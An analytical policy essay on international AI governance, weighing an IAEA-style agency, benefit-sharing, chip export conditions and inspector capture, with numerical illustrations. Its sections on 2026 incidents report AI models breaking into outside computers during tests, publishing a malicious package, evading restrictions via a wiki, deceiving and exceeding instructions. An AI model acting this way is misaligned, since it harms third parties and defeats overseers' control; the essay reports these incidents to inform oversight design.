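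The agency would help members with AI skills and computing infrastructure, and support projects that use AI for public goods. It would also write safety and security standards and check whether companies and countries follow them. At first its staff might only check that companies had published the safety policies they promised. Later they could monitor data centres remotely, using cryptographic methods that do not reveal what the chips are computing, and eventually they might inspect the largest data centres in person.

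A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a much stronger reason to comply. Its parties would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country that came back into compliance could buy them again. Belfield thinks a small group of countries could run the scheme, because the few companies able to make these chips and the necessary equipment are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling would not help a country for long, since its chips would be out of date within a few years.

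The non-proliferation treaty gives IAEA safeguards similar support by restricting nuclear exports, but the agency's safety standards have no such support. Belfield calls his proposed standards "safeguards", though they would cover risk assessments and safety tests as well as security.

However, the agency's promotional work would do little to attract members. Countries would join to get chips, which they could buy without joining if exporters did not restrict sales. An agency that dealt only with safety could also offer access to chips. The training and public projects might still make the system easier to accept. Belfield expects critics to call the system unfair and arrogant, as they do the non-proliferation treaty, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that might object.

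### Certificates and separate institutions

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies or data centres. It would check whether a country's regulations meet international standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI in uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries chips and other inputs. Belfield compares this plan to the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. He sees the choice between checking countries and checking companies or data centres as a matter of degree, but points out that, unlike the IAEA, those bodies have no non-proliferation regime behind them.

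This design doesn't depend on promotion. It works much like the US aviation ratings that kept Mexican airlines from adding American routes until Mexico's regulator met ICAO's standards. The threat should work well on a country that exports a lot, but it would matter less to one that uses AI at home and sells mostly coffee or copper. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether an uncertified AI system had designed a car part.

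*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) would make different bodies responsible for sharing AI and for keeping it safe. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would help underserved societies get and use advanced AI. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Two more bodies would build expert agreement about risks and carry out safety research. The paper, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, treats these groupings as one option among several.

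Ho and colleagues think it would be difficult to persuade states to join the governance organisation and suggest, more speculatively, that access to AI could be an incentive. Two separate bodies could still offer this incentive if the collaborative served only countries that the governance organisation had approved. The need to attract members is therefore a reason to link sharing to safety, but not necessarily to give one agency both jobs.

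*Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) considers what lessons the IAEA's mandate to both promote and control nuclear technology holds for AI governance. It cites the studies by Fuhrmann and by Brown and Kaplow that linked civilian nuclear assistance to weapons programmes. An AI agency could have the same problem, since the skills and chips that let a country build a medical model could also help it build a dangerous one.

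| Design | What a country gets | Who qualifies | What the body checks | Who can cut off supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Advanced chips, plus training and public projects | Countries the agency finds compliant | Companies, data centres and national rules | Governments that export chips |
| Trager and colleagues | Access to certified countries' markets, perhaps also chips | Certified countries | National regulation | Each certified government |
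| Ho and colleagues | Access to advanced AI and help using it | Mainly underserved societies | Compliance with standards, perhaps | The collaborative, for systems it provides |

By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a halt to dangerous advances in AI, while everyone keeps access to current, safe applications. Countries would join mainly for protection. If both of the largest suppliers took part, a country that refused would also have few other sources of frontier AI. The hard part would be getting those two governments to agree.

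### Sharing chips, models or money

Benefit-sharing means efforts to widen international access to what AI produces. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), divides it into three forms. A provider can share the resources for building AI (such as compute, data and skilled people), access to finished models, or the money that AI earns.

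Compute is attractive because a country can use it for almost anything, including training models in its own languages, but the same chips could also train a model that helps people design weapons. Once chips are in another country's data centre, the exporter cannot easily get them back, though it can refuse to send more. Belfield suggests building chips that slow down or stop unless they keep receiving a digital permit. Dennis and colleagues think such controls need much more research.

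Renting out compute over the internet is safer because the provider keeps the chips, can end the service at any time, and may be able to tell whether a customer is training a large model. For the same reasons, a government that wants to be independent will probably value rented compute less than compute it owns.

Even a successful chip embargo protects less over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years. Some of the saving comes from better training methods, which also work on old chips. A country without new chips would fall behind the frontier, but its models might still reach a level of capability that is dangerous today.

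Forms of access to models differ even more in risk. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and modify them, and nobody can recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers and customers send it requests. The provider can refuse harmful requests, limit changes to the model and close an account within minutes.

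Hosted access can be a weak incentive, though. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, according to Dennis and colleagues. In January 2025 a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, or $240 a year, at least a fifth of the average yearly income in low-income countries. An agency could subsidize access, but recipients would still depend on the provider. A government that runs its tax office on a foreign model has to worry about what the provider might demand later.

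Sharing money carries the least direct risk, and recipients can spend it on whatever they need most, such as electricity or clinics, but it is hard to get anyone to pay. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, asks AI companies to promise a share of any enormous future profits. OpenAI began with a cap on investors' returns, with the excess going to a non-profit, but Dennis and colleagues note reports that it planned to abandon the cap. Governments have a poor record of giving too. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

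Money may also attract countries that were unlikely to train a frontier model anyway. A poor country with no large data centres, for example, might gladly sign a safety agreement in return for aid. Dennis and colleagues mention France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as places where companies are trying to reach the frontier. Aid would hardly tempt these countries, but chips or early access to the best models might.

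*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on why the US government might share AI's gains, usefully distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Payments or monitored access to a model can make a country better off without making it a serious rival, while a large shipment of chips might make it one. The essay acknowledges that the distinction is blurry, and cheap access to a model that does excellent scientific research could easily count as either. Countries that want influence over AI will also notice if they are offered only benefits.

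### Building safety into the definition

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's gains "under conditions of safety". The framework has three parts: redistributing money, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Under this definition, handing out the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon would not count as benefit-sharing.

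This is sensible, but someone must still decide which capabilities are too dangerous to share. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), a related set of proposals for India's AI summit in February 2026, shows why that is hard. It recommended a public system offering compute credits, multilingual data and models that run on modest hardware. Countries signing the summit's declaration would have committed to open-weight models, though the proposals also included safeguards against spreading risks.

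A small open model that translates Hausa or advises farmers is probably good to share. But as training gets cheaper, small models will be able to do what only frontier models can do now, so a list of safe models would need constant revision. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends "controlled" flows of compute, algorithms, data and applications to developing countries. Control is realistic for compute but much less so for algorithms, which a recipient can email to anyone.

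### When sharing increases the danger

An agreement could improve every country's security and still make the world less safe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose five countries hold a dangerous model, and each has a 2% chance every year of having it stolen. Twenty other countries want the model. An agency offers to share it with them if all 25 adopt security standards that would halve the chance of a theft from any country holding it. Assume that thefts in different countries are independent.

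| Arrangement | Countries holding weights | Yearly risk for each | Chance of at least one theft a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing, no standards | 5 | 2% | 9.6% |
| The agency shares the weights | 25 | 1% | 22.2% |
| The agency shares hosted access | 5 | 1% | 4.9% |
| The other 20 build their own models without standards | 25 | 2% | 39.7% |

Sharing the weights more than doubles the risk compared with doing nothing, although every holder has become more careful. With hosted access, the agency gets the benefit of the standards without creating new places to steal from. (Customers could still misuse the model, which the example leaves out.)

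The last row shows the best case for sharing weights, in which the twenty countries would otherwise build equally dangerous models of their own. Giving them the weights in return for better security then cuts the risk from 39.7% to 22.2%. But most countries could not afford to train a frontier model alone, and for them hosted access looks clearly better. The argument for sharing more is strongest for the few that could train their own.

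Dennis and colleagues also worry that if sharing brings more developers to the frontier, each may cut back on safety tests to release its models sooner. But sharing could also make a race less intense, because a country that expects a reliable share of the gains has less reason to take risks to win. Which effect is larger probably depends on what is shared. Chips help a country compete, while a promise of money gives it a reason not to if it trusts the promise.

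### Rival suppliers

The offer also has to be better than what countries can get without conditions. The state in the earlier example of conditional aid loses 5 and gains 2 by complying with safety standards, a net loss of 3. Suppose an agency now offers compliant states hosted access to the best available model, worth 10. The state could instead download a somewhat weaker open-weight model without promising anything.

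| Worth of the open-weight model | Payoff if the state complies | Payoff if it does not | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | Complies |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | Complies |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | Does not comply |

The state complies only if the agency's model is worth at least 3 more than the free one. A very valuable offer can therefore fail if the free model is nearly as good. Suppose AI then becomes twice as useful, raising the values of the two models from 10 and 8 to 20 and 16. The free model is still 80% as good, but the gap has grown from 2 to 4, so the state will comply. Rapid progress could therefore strengthen the incentive to comply even if open models keep pace in relative terms.

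The best open-weight models now come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the strongest closed ones. A model from last spring may be good enough for a ministry that wants to summarise documents. A country worried about cyberattacks by newer models has more reason to want the latest.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that people value open models because they increase competition, let developing regions adapt AI to their needs, and give more people a say in how it develops. An agency would offer much the same benefits, but open models provide them without requiring membership. The framework recommends weighing the added risks of each model rather than releasing everything. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes several levels of openness, with developers releasing more capable models only after demonstrating that this is safe. If developers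 everywhere did this, open models would carry some safety conditions of their own, but a single developer that ignored the rules could supply the whole world.

Governments are also competing to supply AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications, partly to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's rivals. Three days later the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. The American order keeps US export controls in place, but these mainly protect national security and do not require a buyer to test its own models for dangerous behaviour.

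Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that this rivalry strongly affects who gets AI's benefits. A supplier that wants allies has reason to drop any condition that might send a customer to its competitor, much as a reactor vendor may sell to a country with a weak regulator. It may instead add conditions that serve its own interests. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could restrict a technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for agreements that share some benefits but mainly preserve its technological lead. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement could be suspected of this, but he replies that US chip controls already exist and that his plan would at least give countries a way to satisfy them.

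Safety conditions would probably hold up best on chips. Free model weights are of limited use without the compute to run them for millions of people, and far fewer companies can make advanced chips than can publish a model. In 2024 Belfield judged that China was years, if not decades, from an independent supply of the best chips. If he is right, exporters could set conditions for some time. Smuggling and better training methods would still weaken those conditions, and a strict embargo gives China more reason to catch up and other countries more reason to buy Chinese chips once it does.

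### Where official efforts stand

On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country can put these measures into practice. He wanted governments to develop it within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)), but his term finishes at the end of December. On 24 November he told the Security Council that countries should agree on shared baselines for frontier systems and shared ways to verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to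 set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

Participants at the summit also proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of compute, and the summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. The summit covered both sharing and safety, but the published accounts describe no rule that a country must meet safety standards before it gets chips or money.

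The UN's approach is closer to the IAEA's training courses than to Belfield's chip agreement, because it would make safety easier for countries without penalising those that neglect it. In some cases the help would itself be safety work. A UN-backed scientific panel noted in November that AI models can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, and it saw value in countries testing models in their own languages. A pool of chips in the Caribbean could be used for those tests, but it would do much less about a dangerous model that an American or Chinese company was training.

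Attendance at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, gives a little evidence about what attracts countries. Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The forum offered them a voice, with no guarantee of chips or money. But sending a delegation is a much smaller commitment than accepting inspections, and some of them may have hoped that assistance would follow.

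Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said yes and argued that it should be a condition of the sale. In most agency proposals, by contrast, the supplier can cut off the customer. Mottley's demand suggests that small states may also value protection from the technology they are buying, which an agency could offer with little risk of spreading dangerous capabilities.

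The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November, concentrates on safety. Its signatories promised to have outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Six countries and ten companies signed at first, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

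Macron also said that companies should have to agree to the Call's principles to get market access. This is closer to the plan by Trager and colleagues than to the IAEA's bargain, since the reward would be customers rather than assistance. It could work if enough large markets took part, because even a company that ignores Paris wants to sell in them. For now it is only a proposal, and companies could easily accept principles as loose as testing "where appropriate" without changing much.

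The United States has chosen a different course. In September, leading executives brought together by Trump signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Finland's president and Norway's prime minister have separately called for control of frontier models, and a Finnish minister said that the Bridgetown summit had heeded their call, according to Telecompaper's report on the meeting. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) describes Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, as another opportunity, but says that Britain would need the United States and China on board. An agency that wanted to trade access for safety would need both countries even more, because they are the source of most of what it could offer and most of what could undercut that offer.

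## Expertise, growth and enforcement power in an AI agency

An AI agency would depend on the United States and China for knowledge as well as for chips and models. Belfield thinks international rules could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies, because hardly anyone else can afford to train frontier systems. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, also finds that most cutting-edge expertise is in a handful of countries and companies within them. An AI agency would therefore have to find many of its specialists in the companies it was checking, whereas the IAEA can borrow reactor specialists from regulators in many countries. This makes the scarcity of experts a weaker argument for pooling them in one agency than it might seem.

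### How an agency would get staff and models

Government institutes are another source of staff. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, usually before release, and several other governments have similar bodies. Belfield would build his agency from the network that connects them. The institutes could specialise, with one studying the inner workings of models and another testing whether models help people make biological weapons. They could also tell one another when a company was about to start a large training run, and none of this requires an agency that promotes AI.

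Testers also need models to test, and in September 2026 AISI's access to them came into doubt. Anthropic did not give it early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry 2026) reported that some people in Britain feared only Washington would review frontier models in future.

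Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from British testers until US officials had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) quotes a senior official who gave a blunter reason, that "they're American companies". By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

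AISI had this trouble because it had no right to access the models. A mixed mandate was not the cause, since the institute's job is safety research. An international agency without treaty powers would also lack a right of access, and the United States might trust the agency less than it trusts Britain.

Promotion could help here by giving the agency something to offer companies. Suppose the agency buys AI services for sixty poorer governments and refuses to buy any model that its own staff have not tested. A company that wanted the contract would have a commercial reason to let the agency test its models. The contract would have to be large, though. If a company had sales of $50 billion a year, a contract worth $200 million a year would increase them by only 0.4%.

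The agency would also come to depend on the company. If its testers found that the model sometimes misled doctors, the agency would have to either tolerate the fault or cut off clinics in sixty countries. Buying from several companies would make it easier to drop one, though it would probably cost more.

### Who can check a company's work

Promotion and safety work share less knowledge in AI than in nuclear power. Someone who helps a health ministry choose a translation tool does not learn how to test whether a frontier model is hiding its abilities.

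Some skills carry over between promotion and safety work. Protecting a data centre from thieves takes much the same skills whether the agency is helping the country that owns it or inspecting it. Aid staff would also see how models fail in languages and workplaces that company testers rarely consider. They would probably learn a good deal about everyday failures but much less about catastrophic ones.

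Anthropic's search for its own failures in 2026 gives some idea of what inspectors would need. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts it had since agreed to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, the company noticed some that the scan had missed, and these contained a fourth incident.

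Preparing for an outside review exposed a gap before the reviewers had reported anything. This is good evidence that independent checks are useful, but METR can provide them without promoting AI.

Anthropic then ran a first scan of about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million it flagged. Human inspectors would have needed nearly 400 working years to spend five minutes on each flagged transcript. An agency would therefore need AI for inspections like this, and the best models for the job might come from the companies under inspection. A government would have reason to doubt a clean report on Claude if Claude had written it. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, hopes that capable AI auditors will help, but adds that people must find them credible.

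Pooling testers also carries a risk. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four Anthropic incidents, and if one agency designed the tests for every company, a single mistake could put many models on the internet at once. Public testers can have accidents too. In August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Several teams with different methods would be less efficient than one, but less likely to all make the same mistake.

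### Whether one company's failure hurts the others

The growth argument works only if a failure at one company damages the whole industry. The incidents of 2026 are a fair but brief test of this.

One company's embarrassment led a rival to look for its own faults and publish them. OpenAI was the first to disclose that its models had broken into outside systems, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own tests (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, 2026). Anthropic found that one model had got into a working database, another had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third had scanned about 9,000 targets. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a fourth case, in which a model used a password it found to take control of a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

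The incidents also had political consequences. In September, after a series of incidents, the White House was weighing the cybersecurity risks of more capable models, Deccan Chronicle reported. By 9 October, a task force under President Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, was telling developers that they must report security incidents. OpenAI was also working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world, according to a statement Muncaster quotes.

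According to Kelly, Anthropic nevertheless released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, thirteen days after it disclosed the fourth incident, and OpenAI released two new models the same day. Nothing comparable to Germany's reactor closures followed the incidents. The launches suggest that both companies still expected plenty of customers, though they do not show how many the companies had lost because of the incidents.

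The incidents may also have done too little damage to test the argument properly. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl frightened whole countries, and an AI disaster of that size might hurt every developer.

Smaller failures may mostly shift customers between companies. Suppose a failure costs a careless company 30 in lost business, but 25 of that goes to its rivals. The industry loses only 5, so a promoter who cares about its total growth has a sixth as much at stake as the company. A promoter of AI could therefore want fewer precautions than the company does, whereas a promoter of nuclear power may want more than a plant's owner does.

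The best evidence for the growth argument came in September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company's head of safety systems said the model had shown high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI gave up sales to avoid these risks, but a model that deceives its user is also a bad product, so in this case the company's interest largely coincided with the public's. The decision also came during a summer of incidents and official attention, so it is hard to know how much commercial caution alone would have achieved.

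AI companies have a further reason to want international safety rules, similar to the one that makes aviation the strongest case for mixed mandates. Belfield expects them to want common standards because they dislike repeating similar tests for a dozen governments. If many countries accepted one agency's test, a company could sell its model in all of them sooner, so safety work would help growth. However, companies would want the test to be quick and predictable, and they would have little reason to want it to be hard.

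### Harms that do not come back to the company

Much of the harm from AI will be harder to trace to its source than the Chernobyl meltdown was. Suppose criminals use a model to write convincing messages and steal $30 each from 20 million people. If investigators can trace only one theft in fifty to the model, and the company has to pay for those, it loses $12 million. A $50 million filter that stopped all the thefts would save the victims $600 million, but the company would lose money by buying it. A promoter of the industry would also have little reason to insist on the filter, because the thefts would hardly affect the industry's sales.

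Fear of a bad reputation cannot make a company fix failures that nobody has seen, and some failures may go unnoticed. In September 2026 a group called the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site to share answers and get around restrictions during a research task. OpenAI confirmed the incident, and Muncaster quotes its admission that the AI community lacks "a clear standard" for reporting such misbehaviour.

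The growth argument is weakest for the largest harms. A company cannot lose more than everything it has, however much damage it does. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion and wipe out an AI industry worth $6 trillion. A precaution that cut its probability from 0.3% to 0.2% would be worth $100 billion to the world but only $6 billion to the industry. If the precaution cost $10 billion, a promoter who cared only about the industry would oppose it.

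Nuclear power and aviation also had the chance to learn from their disasters. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could reverse, the lesson would come too late. Developers can learn some of the same lessons from small incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that summer's cases to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Other developers can look for the same faults before anything worse happens. But they can learn from near misses only if companies disclose them, and a safety body that required reports would lead to more disclosure than a promoter's interest in growth would.

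### What a chip certificate would be worth

The IAEA's defenders argue that it is too weak to be worth influencing. That argument doesn't apply to Belfield's proposed agency, which could cause a country to lose its supply of advanced chips.

Suppose a company plans a data centre that would earn it $10 billion a year, in a country whose certificate is in doubt. A refusal would delay the chips by a year and cost the company $10 billion. Lobbying that lowered the chance of refusal by two percentage points would be worth $200 million, several times what the IAEA's regular budget provides for safety and security in 2026. The company could also afford to hire the agency's best inspectors when they left, and some inspectors might know this while still in the job.

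Companies would push the agency in different directions. A chip manufacturer would like it to certify as many countries as possible, because each one is a customer. A leading AI developer might prefer expensive rules that smaller rivals could not meet. Capture could therefore make some of the agency's rules too strict, though the usual worry about a mixed mandate is that they would be too lax.

Governments would have even more at stake. A country that imports chips would want a lenient finding for itself, while an exporter might want leniency for an ally and a harsh finding for a rival. In July 2026 the Trump administration was already deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* (Constantin 2026). A government that does this is unlikely to leave decisions about chips to inspectors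 it can't influence.

The agency's constitution could make it easier for leading AI powers to influence it. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compare five international security agreements and note that the IAEA reserves 13 of its Board's 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology. They think an AI agency would also have to recognise the role of leading AI powers while representing other countries. Reserving seats for those powers may be the only way to get them to join, but it would give permanent seats to the governments whose companies the agency most needed to inspect.

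A promotional mandate would add a smaller pressure from inside. If the agency could give training and computing power only to certified countries, every refusal to certify a country would shrink its aid programme. The head of that programme would have fewer projects to show donors and would probably ask the inspectors whether the problem was really so serious.

These dangers apply mainly to the stronger designs. A UN body that trained regulators and published voluntary tests would have about as little to sell as the IAEA, and the IAEA's defence would apply to it about as well. It would have some influence over national rules, and companies would want to shape its wording, but nobody would lose a data centre because of its findings.

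### Objections to the nuclear model

Some critics doubt that an AI agency should resemble the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, accept that the IAEA's safeguards have been very successful but object that the technologies differ. Governments created the IAEA after seeing what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas Afina and Lewis saw "no hard scientific evidence" in 2023 that AI posed a catastrophic risk. Nuclear weapons also need rare materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is largely software that people can copy and use almost anywhere.

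On the evidence of risk, Belfield replies that the main governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will show how serious particular dangers are. The incidents of 2026 partly support him. Models broke into real organisations' computers without anyone telling them to attack real targets, so the concern is not just hypothetical. But these incidents were far from catastrophic, and governments that agree about a danger may not agree to let inspectors in.

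On software, Belfield answers that training a frontier model is a very physical activity. He expects that by 2030 a single training run could need five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. The chips also come from few suppliers. Many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the sensitive, export-controlled nuclear goods. Brundage agrees that chip supply is easier to monitor than nuclear supply.

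This is a good answer for training but not for what happens afterwards, because an inspector who watches a data centre may still miss an employee who copies the finished weights. Belfield also concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if better methods let people train frontier models without huge data centres.

He mentions a third criticism, that the IAEA has already failed. He replies that most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. That may be true, but safeguards concern weapons, so their success does not show that an agency that promotes a technology will judge its safety well.

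Brundage likes the idea of an IAEA for AI but worries that it would not be enough. He was writing during Israel's war with Iran, when hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings about Iran's nuclear programme, yet, as he put it, "bombs are still falling". He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could track the ten largest data centres, but they would struggle to tell whether a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing down research. While a country may need months to turn its nuclear material into a bomb, a dangerous change to an AI system might take hours, leaving no time for a committee to meet.

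One of Brundage's requirements is that everyone trust the agency as an expert body concerned solely with the facts. An agency that also had AI projects to defend would find this trust harder to earn, since a government that received a bad report could question whose interests the agency was serving. Yet Brundage thinks the IAEA, which has always promoted nuclear energy, has largely earned such trust. This is some evidence that promotion and credible inspection can coexist, at least when inspectors can measure uranium. Judging whether an AI model is safe leaves more room for opinion, so governments could more easily suspect the agency of bias.

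Wasil (2024) accepts in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that international inspectors provide valuable information, but points out that they depend on powerful countries to act on it. For example, the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but stricter measures failed in the UN Security Council, where Russia supported Syria. The United States weakened the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran by leaving it in 2018. Belfield's scheme would avoid the Security Council, because the countries that export chips could act on the agency's findings themselves. But they could also ignore a finding against an ally, and there are so few exporters that one could undo the embargo if it kept selling chips.

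The critics' alternatives mostly separate safety work from aid. Afina and Lewis suggest a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would approve AI products in stages after audits and risk assessments, and an international panel that would gather evidence, as the UN climate panel does. Nabil wants existing UN bodies to deal with AI in their own fields, and sees a role for the UN in helping developing countries set up their own ways of assessing risk. These plans would avoid a conflict between safety and promotion but not the risk of capture, since companies would have good reason to influence a body that could keep their products off the market.

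### Ways to protect the inspectors

If governments still want one system that both shares AI and makes it safe, they can protect its safety judgements in several ways, but each makes it harder for the sharing work and the safety work to help each other.

| Remedy | What it would prevent | Cost in coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Separate departments under one head | Aid managers changing an inspector's report | Small, though staff may share less |
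| A separate benefit fund and inspectorate | A single head trading safety against aid | Slower warnings and some duplicated work |
| Independent appointment and funding | Governments threatening jobs or budgets | Members cannot quickly move money or replace a poor chief |
| Published findings | Officials quietly softening a report | Companies and governments may reveal less |
| Fixed rules for releasing benefits | Bargaining over individual countries | Staff cannot adjust for unusual cases |

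The IAEA keeps promotion and safety in separate departments, but the Director General is in charge of both. That arrangement is probably good enough for an AI agency that only trains regulators and offers voluntary tests, but it offers little protection if the agency's findings decide who can buy chips.

A separate fund and inspectorate, along the lines that Ho and colleagues sketched, would protect the inspectors better. The fund would need to know little more than whether a country had passed inspection and how long the pass lasted. The main loss would be informal knowledge. Engineers installing donated computer systems would need a clear duty to tell the inspectorate if they noticed, for example, that a rack of chips had disappeared, and host governments might then be less willing to let them look around. This loss seems tolerable, because engineers can describe something like missing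 chips in a short written report.

Independence also depends on how the chief inspector is appointed and how the inspectorate is funded. A chief limited to a single seven-year term would not need to please governments to win a second, but a poor chief would be hard to remove. A levy on chip sales would free the inspectorate from annual arguments with governments over money, but it would also give the inspectorate a financial interest in the industry's growth. A 0.1% levy on a $400 billion market, for example, would raise $400 million a year, and more whenever sales rose. Government contributions fixed several years in advance would avoid this conflict of interest, but governments would have to pay on time, which the IAEA's members have not always done.

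Rules about inspectors' later jobs would matter as much. The agency could bar inspectors from working for AI companies for two years after they leave, but some of the best candidates would then not apply. With fewer experts, the agency would depend more on what companies told it. Paying former inspectors during those two years would help, but it would add to the agency's costs.

Published findings would let outsiders see whether the agency treated an ally and a rival alike. Companies would object that reports could expose their trade secrets. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied for this reason against a plan to verify the ban on biological weapons, and Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected such a plan. A detailed account of how a model broke out of a test could also help others repeat it. The agency could publish its verdict at once and the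 technical details after a fixed delay, perhaps ninety days, to give companies time to fix weaknesses. The delay should be the same for everyone, because a variable delay would invite lobbying over its length.

Fixed rules for releasing benefits would also protect the aid side from pressure, since its managers could truthfully say they had no choice. But the pressure on inspectors would depend on how the rules work. Suppose a country receives $100 million of computing credits if it scores at least 80 out of 100 in a safety review, and nothing if it scores lower. One disputed point could then be worth $100 million, and the inspector who awards it would come under enormous pressure. If each point above 60 released $2.5 million instead, a perfect score would still earn $100 million, but a disputed point would be worth only $2.5 million. However, a country could then settle for a score of 75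 and collect $37.5 million without fixing its worst problem. The rules could prevent this by making a few requirements compulsory, such as protecting model weights from theft, though lobbyists would then concentrate on those requirements.
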